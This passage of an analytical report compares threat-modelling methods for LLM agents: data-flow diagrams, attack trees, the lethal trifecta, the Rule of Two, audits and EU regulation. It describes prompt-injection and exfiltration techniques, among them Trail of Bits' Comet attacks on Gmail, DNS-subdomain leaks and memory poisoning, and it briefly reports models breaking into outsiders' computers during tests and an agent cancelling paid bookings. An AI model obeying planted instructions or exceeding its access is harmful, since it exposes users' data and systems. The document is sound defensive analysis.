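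Trail of Bits defines CTX_OUT to include any tool that can cause a web request. Its researchers leaked a stolen word by having an agent open a made-up subdomain of wikipedia.org, an approved site, with the word in the subdomain's name. Looking up the name alone revealed the word to someone watching unencrypted network traffic. They also hid data in Google searches alongside very rare terms, because a website owner can use Google's own tools to monitor searches containing those terms. An engineer who listed only tools for sending messages would have missed both channels.

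The attacks worked on several products, which Trail of Bits doesn't name because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. It also gives no success rates. The classes are therefore a well-illustrated checklist, but outsiders can't tell how many flaws a team using it would miss.

The most direct fix is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser that isn't logged in anywhere. This blocks CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN, but the agent then can't use the accounts that make it convenient. As a longer-term solution, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every site and file whose content had entered the chat. The agent could contact any site if the list was empty, only the listed site if there was one, and none if there were two or more, because nobody could tell which of them had influenced the model.

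The Trail of Bits proposal would stop a malicious page from sending the agent to Gmail. It would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops, because it couldn't open the second shop's page after opening the first. Some attacks need only one site. In one of the firm's demonstrations, a malicious Instagram message made an agent collect the user's contact names, which the agent could have sent back through Instagram's chat. Trail of Bits acknowledges that the proposal needs more research.

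### The audit of Comet

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes the firm's work for Perplexity in April 2025, before the Comet browser launched. The analysts diagrammed two main zones: the user's computer, with its cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the assistant's sessions. The assistant's tools connected the two and could fetch web pages, control the browser and search its history. The diagram suggested that an attacker could use these tools to take private data from sites where the user was logged in, so the team looked for wording that would make the assistant do it.

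The team found four techniques that worked: instructions for summarizing the page, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake messages from the user. It built five attacks from them, and each stole email from Gmail when the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page. In one, the page was presented as three fragments that the assistant had to fetch and combine. The first fragment's address redirected to Gmail. The assistant copied the user's email from there into the address of a page that supposedly joined the fragments.

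The audit is good evidence that analysts can use a diagram to develop working attacks before a launch, but weaker evidence that they needed the diagram. Rehberger had used a web page to steal Gmail messages through ChatGPT's plugins in May 2023, so experienced testers might well have tried the same thing on Comet without one.

The route also remained open after the audit. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credits Trail of Bits with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". In July, however, Brave could still use a Reddit comment to send Comet's assistant to Gmail. The comment told the assistant to request a login code at Perplexity's address with an extra dot at the end, which counts as a different domain and so bypassed the existing login. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that several research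 groups had found serious flaws in Comet by October.

Trail of Bits recommends giving system instructions, user requests and outside content separate levels of trust. The summary feature that Brave tested still mixed the page's text with the user's request. Perplexity may have blocked the particular attacks from the audit without fixing the underlying weakness, but outsiders can't easily tell.

### Attack trees

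An analyst can also start from the harm and work backwards. The harm goes at the root of an attack tree, and the branches show what an attacker would have to achieve, down to specific entry points such as a support email.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses such trees in a four-stage procedure. The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram and lists the assets, then asks the owner how bad it would be if someone read, altered or blocked each one. Next, the analyst builds a tree for each serious harm, and finally rates the risk. The paper's example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, used by an imagined developer who runs an online booking service. The developer instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram and lets it answer customers' emails and query the customer database.

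In one scenario, a malicious customer tries to steal other customers' records by hiding instructions in an email attachment. The customer has to manipulate the model and also get the data out. For each of these two objectives, the analyst takes the rating of the easiest method, because an attacker would choose it. The attack needs both, so the lower of the two ratings applies:

likelihood = min(easiest way to manipulate the model, easiest way to get data out).

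Risk is likelihood times impact, each scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high). With OpenClaw's default settings, both are high, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9, the maximum.

If the developer runs the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access, the agent can no longer send data with a command-line program. But its email tool runs outside the sandbox, and Telegram automatically loads any image whose address appears in a reply. The easiest way to get data out therefore still rates 3, and the risk stays at 9. The risk falls to 3 only when the developer also limits whom the agent can email and filters data-carrying addresses out of its replies. The manipulation rating stays high throughout because reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job.

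The trees also cover accidents. In another scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent leaves the word "unpaid" out of its database command and cancels the paid ones too. A sandbox wouldn't help here, but giving the agent read-only access to the database reduces the risk from 6 to 3.

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are expert judgments about one invented deployment, and that a tree can contain only attacks that the analyst knows about or that published catalogues list. Microsoft objects to multiplying likelihood by impact for very widely used products, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. The objection matters less for a developer with one agent. The most convincing finding is that the sandbox leaves the risk unchanged, because this follows from where the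 tools run and hardly depends on the exact ratings.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, add defences to the tree so that a team can compare them. They model a healthcare assistant and three harms: manipulated medical guidance, leaked patient records and loss of access. To rate each step, they look up a similar published vulnerability and use its exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard scale:

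E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

The four factors stand for how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user must act. An easy remote attack scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. If the attack is complex, the second factor drops from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score drops to 2.22.

For prompt injection, the attacker first has to gain a foothold, for example by hijacking a user's computer, and then inject the text. The harder step determines the score for the whole path:

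| Defences | Gaining a foothold | Injecting the text | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Protect users' computers only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Clean up and separate prompts only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Protect all five possible footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Protect all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Protecting users' computers achieves fairly little, because the attacker can switch to the next easiest foothold. Human approval is the most expensive measure, and it doesn't improve the final score once the footholds are secure. Nagaraja and Bahsi still consider it useful as a last safeguard.

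Nagaraja and Bahsi ran no attacks, and their scores often don't distinguish one danger from another. With no defences in place, 13 of the 15 main branches have the same overall severity, 7.5 out of 10. They attribute this to their assumptions about attackers and impact, and recommend using the scores to compare defences.

More seriously, the tree requires a foothold even for indirect injection. All five footholds involve a hijacked account or computer, a stolen key, an intercepted connection or a malicious user. EchoLeak's attacker needed none of these and only had to send an email. A hospital could secure all five and improve its score without reducing the danger from a stranger's document.

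### Rules on combinations

Trees take time and expertise, so some people have looked for a rule that a developer can apply in minutes. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow planted instructions and send the data to the attacker. Loading an image or offering a link for the user to click counts as external communication.

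Willison supports the rule with a list of 17 affected products and features, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The list includes Slack, Grok and, in December 2024, Claude's iOS app, which came after Anthropic's quick fix for an image leak in 2023. He writes that the vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. ChatGPT's image leak was an exception, since even a partial fix took eight months. Vendors can't do this for users who combine tools from different companies themselves, and he advises those users to avoid the combination entirely.

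The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" includes deleting a file or making a booking. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

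In Meta's example, a spam message instructs an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. The developer can guard against this by letting the assistant read email only from trusted senders, keeping it away from real data, or letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Each choice removes something that people want from an email assistant. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For instance, it could research on the open web without private data, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal systems.

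Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as theft. Soon afterwards, he objected to Meta's diagram labelling the combination of A and C "safe", because an agent with no private data can still do damage if a stranger controls what it changes. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public website could deface the site. The rule's developers accepted the objection, changed the diagram and described the rule as a minimum.

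The rule also misses other harms. The agent that cancelled paid bookings had B and C but was following its owner's request, so it complied with the rule. An assistant with only A and B can still give its user a stranger's false information. Meta lists agents' own mistakes and misinformation in their answers among the problems the rule does not address.

The main argument for such rules is that the alternatives have done badly. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success, but attackers who could adapt to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human attackers in a 500-person contest beat all 12. These results are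 a strong reason not to rely on filters, but neither the paper nor Meta reports how many attacks the Rule of Two would prevent.

It is easier to see how the rule makes products less useful. An ordinary email assistant reads strangers' messages, searches the mailbox and sends replies, so the rule requires supervision. Meta concedes that supervision suits some products poorly, such as agents that work in the background, and that users may confirm warnings without thinking. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that approval requests may create only the illusion of oversight, and Anthropic's experience with Claude Code suggests that this worry is justified.

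### Tests of the complete product

The Comet audit tested the whole product, counting an attack as successful only if email reached the attacker's server. A team could test the imagined email assistant in the same way by planting instructions in each of the three inputs and a distinctive made-up secret in each of the four stores, then watching the outward channel for the secrets. The test has to include every app that customers use. After OpenAI added its first link check, ChatGPT's website could have passed such a test while iPhone users remained exposed.

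OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends tracing untrusted text all the way to its effect and checking that an independent control limits the damage. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the project contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The tester checks whether the project's own rules block the change if the agent tries to follow those instructions. A tester who looked only at the model would count the attempt as a failure without learning whether the product could contain it.

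In its guide, OpenAI also recommends that companies test capabilities in combination, such as access to sensitive data together with the ability to send messages. But it advises them to begin threat modelling with separate components, because this is easier. This is a sensible first step, though a busy team may never go on to test the combinations. The guide contains advice but doesn't report any results.

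An assistant that resists one version of an attack may still fall for another. One of the Comet attacks included a fake system warning with three accidental misspellings. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A team that tried only the corrected version would have recorded a success for the defence. Testers therefore need to try many variations of each attack and keep revising the ones that fail. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many agent security problems also lack standard tests, so customers have no good way to compare two products' results.

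### ChatGPT's memory as a test case

Most of the methods above appeared in their present form after OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not using them. But we can still ask whether a team that followed each of them would have found Rehberger's attack before launch. In that attack, a memory he planted leaked later conversations through images.

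A data-flow diagram probably would have exposed the problem by showing memory as a new box, with an arrow coming in from a chat that may contain a stranger's text and an arrow going out to every later chat. However, Trail of Bits' zones for browser agents would hide this if an analyst copied them unchanged, because they put the whole chat, including its history and stored state, in one zone. Text that moves from today's conversation to tomorrow's would then cross no boundary, so the analyst would have to draw each conversation as its own zone. Microsoft's advice fits this case better. It treats the process that assembles the model's prompt as a security boundary, and lists storing and reusing text among the places where unexamined trust builds up.

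The attack trees do worse. Van hamme and colleagues list nine harmful scenarios for OpenClaw and rate the impact of all but one, poisoned memory, as high. They also mark the confidentiality of conversation history and memory as not applicable to that deployment, although Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT violated it. The method uses OWASP's catalogue as a source of attacks, but in early 2024 the catalogue had no entry for memory poisoning. Nagaraja and Bahsi include memory poisoning, but as a way to corrupt medical guidance.

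The lethal trifecta would have flagged ChatGPT even before it had memory, since it already handled private conversations, read web pages and loaded images. Adding memory would not have changed that result, so a company that had already decided to accept the risk would have received no new warning.

The Rule of Two can miss this attack because it applies to one session at a time. In the first session, ChatGPT reads a malicious page and saves a memory. In the second, it handles a private conversation and loads an image, but reads no web page. Each session can appear to have only two of the three properties, yet together they complete the attack. Meta does not specify whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. If it does, saving the memory counts as property C in the first session. A developer could also treat all stored memories as untrusted input, which would make the second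 session break the rule.

Testers would have found the attack only if they had opened a second conversation after planting the instruction, because no data leaked during the first.

The change does show up in the path count. In the email example, five of the 40 paths run from memory to an image request, and all five are new. But the team can use the count only to decide where to look. OpenAI had Rehberger's reports on both memory and images and did not connect them, so better methods would have helped only if someone had acted on the result.

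### Keeping the inventory current

A threat model describes a system as it was on the day of the review. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) gives clients a procedure for updating the model without repeating the whole exercise. While a system is still changing, the firm recommends maintaining only a short list of the trust zones, the connections between them, the possible attackers and the assumptions that security depends on. Developers usually submit a major change as a "pull request", which colleagues review before it becomes part of the product. Trail of Bits wants each of these requests to include a threat model update that must be completed before the change can be merged. Alternatively, one named person can be responsible for keeping the model up to date.

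Developers then check whether the change adds a component, a trust zone, a new kind of attacker or a connection that crosses a boundary. For each new connection, they check whether it breaks an earlier assumption and whether it lets anyone reach data they couldn't reach before. ChatGPT's memory would have counted as a new component, and by checking access, developers would have found that the author of a web page could now influence future conversations.

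OpenAI's guide applies similar checks to tools. It recommends an inventory that records each tool's owner, the agents that may use it and its expected effect. It also describes a tool as "a capability grant, not a convenience", much as Anthropic described its allowlist after the Cowork leak. An update may give a read-only connection to another service the ability to change records, and OpenAI recommends blocking that ability until the tool's owner has reviewed it.

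Some changes happen without any update by the product's own developers. For example, no pull request would have revealed that the domain on Salesforce's allowlist had expired. A team has to recheck such assumptions on a schedule and check that the running system matches the diagram. Trail of Bits gives the example of confirming that part of the network has the traffic rules the threat model assumes. Anthropic did not do this for its security tests in early 2026.

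## Whether to assess the model or the product, and the rules that followed

Diagrams, attack trees and combination rules are all ways to assess the whole product, but AI companies and regulators have put much of their effort into assessing the model by itself.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to this focus in *AI safety is not a model property*, a post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology (then called AI Snake Oil). They wrote that people in AI assume that safety is a property of the model, but rarely say so. Their examples included companies that test models for misuse before release, and policymakers who want to regulate models by the amount of computation used in training.

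Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether a piece of text does harm usually depends on how someone uses it.
2. The model seldom has that information, and a person with bad intentions can withhold it.
3. A model can therefore prevent this kind of misuse only by refusing a whole category of requests, most of them harmless.
4. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output.

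A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link, and an honest colleague might write exactly the same email. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The model could rule out phishing only by not writing emails at all. Email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses are better placed to stop phishing because they can check the link.

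Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biological weapons, since most of what an attacker would need to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work. They also cite research on vaccine hesitancy that found true but misleading content on social media had 50 times the effect of false content. A model that never wrote a falsehood could still help a propagandist by summarizing accurate news stories.

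The second step matters most, and it depends partly on the product. A company has access to more information than its model gets in a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an analyst can look through hundreds of requests from one account, sometimes with the finished attack as evidence, so it is easier to detect misuse afterwards than to prevent it with the model. An agent that opens links also has more context than the chatbots of early 2024. But someone who only wants the text of an email can still ask for just that.

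Their claim is mainly about users who can misuse a model without breaking its safety rules. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorized. They had also made an exception for intimate images created without consent, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They expect the argument to apply "less strongly" to prompt injection, which they do not analyse.

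Their caution about prompt injection seems right. The attacker's text is in the model's input, whereas in the phishing case the model gets only a request for an ordinary email. But the model has no reliable way to tell whose text it is reading, although the surrounding software can identify which part came from a web page. The model also can't ignore every instruction in a document, because a user may want it to follow an installation guide. Defences outside the model are therefore still necessary, but training the model helps much more here than it does against phishing.

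Narayanan and Kapoor think the assumption has lasted because "it would be convenient for everyone if it were true". If it were, a company could settle before release whether its model was safe, and its liability would be fairly clear. They give no evidence for this explanation, but it may help explain the bare-model picture. They also predicted that developers would avoid building the strongest possible attack tests, for fear of finding dangers they could not fix. Several leading developers have since run demanding hacking tests and published alarming results, so the incentive to avoid such tests was probably weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

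### The case for safeguards in the model

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepted several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objected to their blanket statement. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that deciding which takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that aligning models is not useless, so the two sides differ mainly over how much to rely on safety measures in the model.

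There are good reasons to build safeguards against prompt injection into the model. Training a model once gives some protection to every product built on it, including those whose developers added no safeguards of their own. The model may also be the only automatic defence when the harm lies in the answer itself. If hidden text in a CV makes the model overrate a job applicant, the recruiter receives the inflated score in an ordinary reply, which an allowlist would not block.

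In other cases the model can do very little. When an Anthropic employee pasted a colleague's supposed request into Claude Code, the malicious instruction came from the user, whose instructions Claude is supposed to follow. Anthropic writes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) takes a view close to O'Keefe's. It sorts controls into three layers: the training data, the model's weights and internal representations, and guardrails on what the finished system reads, writes and does. Each layer fails in its own ways when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. It lists as one difficulty that the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends, a point Narayanan and Kapoor also make about biology.

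However, layered defenses help only to the extent that they fail independently. In the EchoLeak attack, a single email got past Microsoft's classifier, link filter and image allowlist.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

Companies usually report a model's resistance to prompt injection as a percentage. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks on agents, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and about 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts in which they could adapt.

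These are low rates, but an attacker on the internet can reach many people. If a million injections reach the model and each has a 0.1% chance, then

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

of them succeed. In a plain text box, that means about a thousand misleading answers. In an assistant connected to email, it could mean a thousand mailboxes. The rate is the same in both cases, and nothing in it tells a buyer which of the two to expect.

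The million also has to consist of attacks, not ordinary documents. If one email in 100,000 contained an injection, an assistant would have to read 100 billion emails to encounter a million injections. Estimating the number of successful attacks therefore requires knowing how often people attack the product as well as how often attacks succeed against the model.

The figure for 100 attempts looks much worse, but persistence alone could account for it. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

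1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%,

which is more than Anthropic reports. Some targets are probably harder than others, and the 0.1% is rounded.

Which figure matters depends on the attacker. Suppose a criminal can send 100,000 injections. If each goes to a different person, about 100 succeed. If 1,000 people get 100 each, the attack succeeds against 50 to 60 of them. A criminal who will take anyone's data therefore does better to spread the attempts out, while one who wants a particular executive's email has to keep targeting that executive, who faces a 5 to 6% risk over 100 attempts.

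A benchmark also covers only the attack routes its designers included. In Anthropic's internal exercise, where the instruction arrived through the user, Claude gave up the login credentials almost every time. Anthropic doesn't name the model it used, so this isn't a fair comparison with Opus 4.7, but it shows how much a success rate can change when the attacker takes another route into the same product.

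The figures work well for comparing models under the same conditions, or one company's models over time. They can't show that a product is safe, and Anthropic does not use them that way. It writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective" and so is not enough on its own.

### When testing the model makes a product look worse

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organisation Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials and other experts to rate AI models' answers to questions that a voter might ask. The group put 26 questions to five models, including GPT-4, Claude and Meta's Llama 2. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that most raters found 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. For example, one of Llama 2's answers was that Californians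 could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States.

The organisers had queried the models through APIs, the interfaces developers use, so that they could send each question to all five at once. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said this made the analysis "meaningless". Llama 2 was a model for developers, he wrote, and the public would use a product called Meta AI. When Meta tried the same questions on Meta AI, most replies directed users to official election information. Google also said that its API might perform differently from its chatbot. Anthropic had announced a pop-up that would send Claude's users to a voting website, but it would not appear through the API.

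Proof News had acknowledged this limitation in its article. It replied that developers build apps and websites on these APIs, so voters may use the models without knowing it. Two public chatbots, Perplexity Labs and Poe, used Llama 2 at the time. Fortune (2024) reported that Roberts referred to a guide for developers but wasn't sure whether it mentioned elections. Proof News found that it didn't. The results were therefore relevant to apps that added nothing to the model, but misleading about Meta's own chatbot.

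In March the journalists put six of the questions to the public chatbots. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta AI and Google's Gemini worked as their makers had described. Meta AI linked to a government website, and Gemini suggested a Google search. But ChatGPT and Claude never sent users to the voting websites that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised. Anthropic said that "a couple of bugs" had delayed its safeguard. Even if a company is right that a test of its model ignores the product's safeguards, outsiders still have to check that those safeguards are in place.

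ChatGPT and Claude did answer some questions better than the models had in January. Both now correctly said that Texas law prohibits wearing a candidate's campaign clothing near the polls. But the models had also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the products' safeguards. The January test used GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*, while the chatbots in March ran on GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

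Narayanan and Kapoor had cited the January test as a case where it makes sense to study models, since people may rely on a model's bad advice. Meta's objection suggests that even in that case the answer depends on the product.

A single product can also behave differently for different users. States United's *AI and Elections* tested a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI on an account with a history of reading election-sceptic pages. All three sent users to their state's official election website only some of the time. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI arranged before the 2026 midterms to get voting and registration information from the organisation Democracy Works, a source that a test of the model alone would leave out.

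### Safety documents for agents

Developers usually publish more about the model inside an agent than about the agent itself. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected the public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Only four agents had their own system card, a report in which the developer describes a new system and its safety tests. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, though another passage of the paper counts two. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23.

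The most autonomous agents were not much better at disclosing safety evaluations. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers may get "false assurance from model-only documentation", because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. Responsibility is also often divided. For example, HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers set up agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use their agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. An OpenAI report on the model would not describe what each customer had connected to it.

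The Index also gives a reason to test models. Nearly all the agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so evaluators can learn something about most of the market by studying a handful of models. A weakness in one of those families could also affect many agents at once.

These figures count published documents, and a developer may have run tests without publishing them. For example, the Index found no third-party testing for Perplexity's Comet, although Trail of Bits had audited that browser in April 2025. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies responded in substance. The Index is therefore good evidence of what a buyer could find out at the end of 2025, but weaker evidence of what the developers knew.

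### Audits when a system gains an affordance

Two years before the Index, Sharkey and colleagues had proposed auditing any decision to expand an AI system's affordances. A system's absolute capabilities and its affordances can grow separately, and in their scheme an increase in either calls for more auditing. A modest model with access to many tools might therefore need as much scrutiny as a powerful model with none.

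They count releasing a system to more people, as well as giving it new tools, as expanding its affordances. They therefore recommend releasing it in stages, first to trusted evaluators and finally to the public, with an audit before each stage. Even a new system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, could change what the system can do enough to justify another audit.

Under this proposal, OpenAI would have needed audits before adding plugins in 2023 and memory in 2024, and Anthropic would have needed one before giving Claude a code environment with network access in 2025. But an audit can miss risks that the auditor's threat model leaves out. For example, an auditor who asked only whether Anthropic's servers were trustworthy would have approved the allowlist.

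The proposal also covers the period before release. Many frameworks separate training from deployment and treat deployment as the point where danger begins. Sharkey and colleagues replace this distinction with affordances, because a system may have dangerous access while still in development. One of their examples is unconstrained internet access, which is close to what Anthropic's models had by mistake in the 2026 security tests. But an audit of decisions to expand access would not have caught that mistake, because nobody had decided to grant the access.

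The obvious objection is that companies change their products constantly, and an outside audit of every new tool and system prompt would be expensive and slow them a great deal. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that they put safety ahead of cost and political feasibility, and describe their paper as a menu of options. Their concern is catastrophic risk, so they might not want a full audit of a feature that leaks one user's chats, but they would still need a rule for deciding which changes are small enough to skip one.

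### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union adopted a rule of this kind in July 2025, when it published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one part of the code, covers the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

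The chapter applies to providers of models "and not AI systems", but in the same recital signatories recognise that they should consider the system's architecture and the other software that may incorporate the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

Several provisions put this into practice. Under Measure 1.2, companies run lighter tests at "trigger points" they define themselves, for example by the amount of computing power used or a change in affordances. They carry out a full assessment before they first release the model. Appendix 3.2 requires tests to match the model's expected use, with equivalent tools and supporting software. A company planning to sell a browsing agent could not rely on tests of the model without a browser. A company that also runs its own products must monitor the model as part of those products after release.

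Companies submit the results to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report, where they explain why they consider the risks acceptable. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, much as OWASP advises writing assumptions down. For instance, a company might write that its reasoning holds only while the model has no unrestricted internet access.

Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". Examples include a material change in the model's affordances, "such as through … access to additional tools", and a material change in how people integrate the model into AI systems. Serious incidents and near misses also count. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must complete a new full assessment before releasing the change.

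This is close to OWASP's test for reopening a threat model, and it puts the review before the launch. But OWASP's test applies to any new data flow, while a company applying Measure 7.6 must first decide that the change is material.

### Memory and code execution under Measure 7.6

OpenAI launched its first code interpreter in 2023 and ChatGPT's memory in 2024, so a code from 2025 could not have applied to either launch. We can still ask what would have happened if the code had been in force then.

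Memory would probably have counted as a change in affordances. The model calls a tool to save each memory, and the code's glossary treats versions of a model with different tools as versions of the same model. But the report that OpenAI would have had to update is about systemic risks. The European Commission's code specifies four that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
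- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

A planted memory that leaks one person's conversations is none of these. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, and the code mentions privacy among the things to consider. But a risk qualifies only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely enough to significantly affect the EU market. Rehberger's attack only needed a model that could save a sentence and write a web address, so OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that memory did not undermine its justification.

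The feature might still have come up later, because companies must update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions. One exception is for models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. The code does not require the change to be material, so a model that had gained memory would not qualify. But the updated report would cover systemic risks, and might have mentioned memory without examining the leak.

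Code execution is a stronger case, because a model that can run programs and contact other computers may be able to attack them. Anthropic gave Claude its code environment in September 2025, after the code of practice was published. A review under Measure 7.6 would probably have covered whether Claude could use the network to break into other people's systems. Anthropic could have reviewed that question thoroughly and still missed the upload route that Rehberger found, which required no break-in.

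The code fits the security tests of 2026 better than it fits any of the product flaws. It covers development before release, and models broke into outsiders' computers during those tests. It also suggests that companies document the test environment and how it differs from the real world. If Anthropic and Irregular had done this together and checked the result, they might well have found the open connection.

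Two limits would remain even if every company followed the code carefully. First, the provider makes the initial decision about what is material, and it has a commercial reason to decide that a new feature isn't. Second, a firm that builds an agent on another company's model has no duties under this chapter. The model's provider has to match that firm's setup in its tests only if it knows about the setup and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

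### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. So when Anthropic launched Claude's code environment and later Cowork, nobody could yet fine it for a poor assessment.

That changed on 2 August 2026, Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also demand documents and order a company to correct a problem.

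Twelve days before these powers began, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who is responsible for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. Under the Code of Practice, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

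The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This doesn't yet show how the Office will interpret a "material" change in affordances, and the Office may not have the staff to check many such judgments. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for an AI safety unit of 100.

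Outsiders can help to some extent. Gao describes one channel for companies that build on a model to complain if its provider falls short on technical documentation or cybersecurity, and another for people to report violations confidentially. An agent developer who received too little information about a model could use the first channel.

The AI Act also has rules for whole AI systems. It bans some practices outright, and since August 2026 it has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, as Gao explains. Neither rule deals with attacks like those on ChatGPT and Copilot. The Act has further rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These would cover a tool that scores job applications, so they might eventually help the recruiter misled by a doctored CV, but they probably would not cover an ordinary email assistant. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December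 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has a reporting trigger similar to the one in Measure 7.6. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. That wording seems to fit a retrained model better than an old model with a new tool, so a company could probably add memory or email access without publishing a report.
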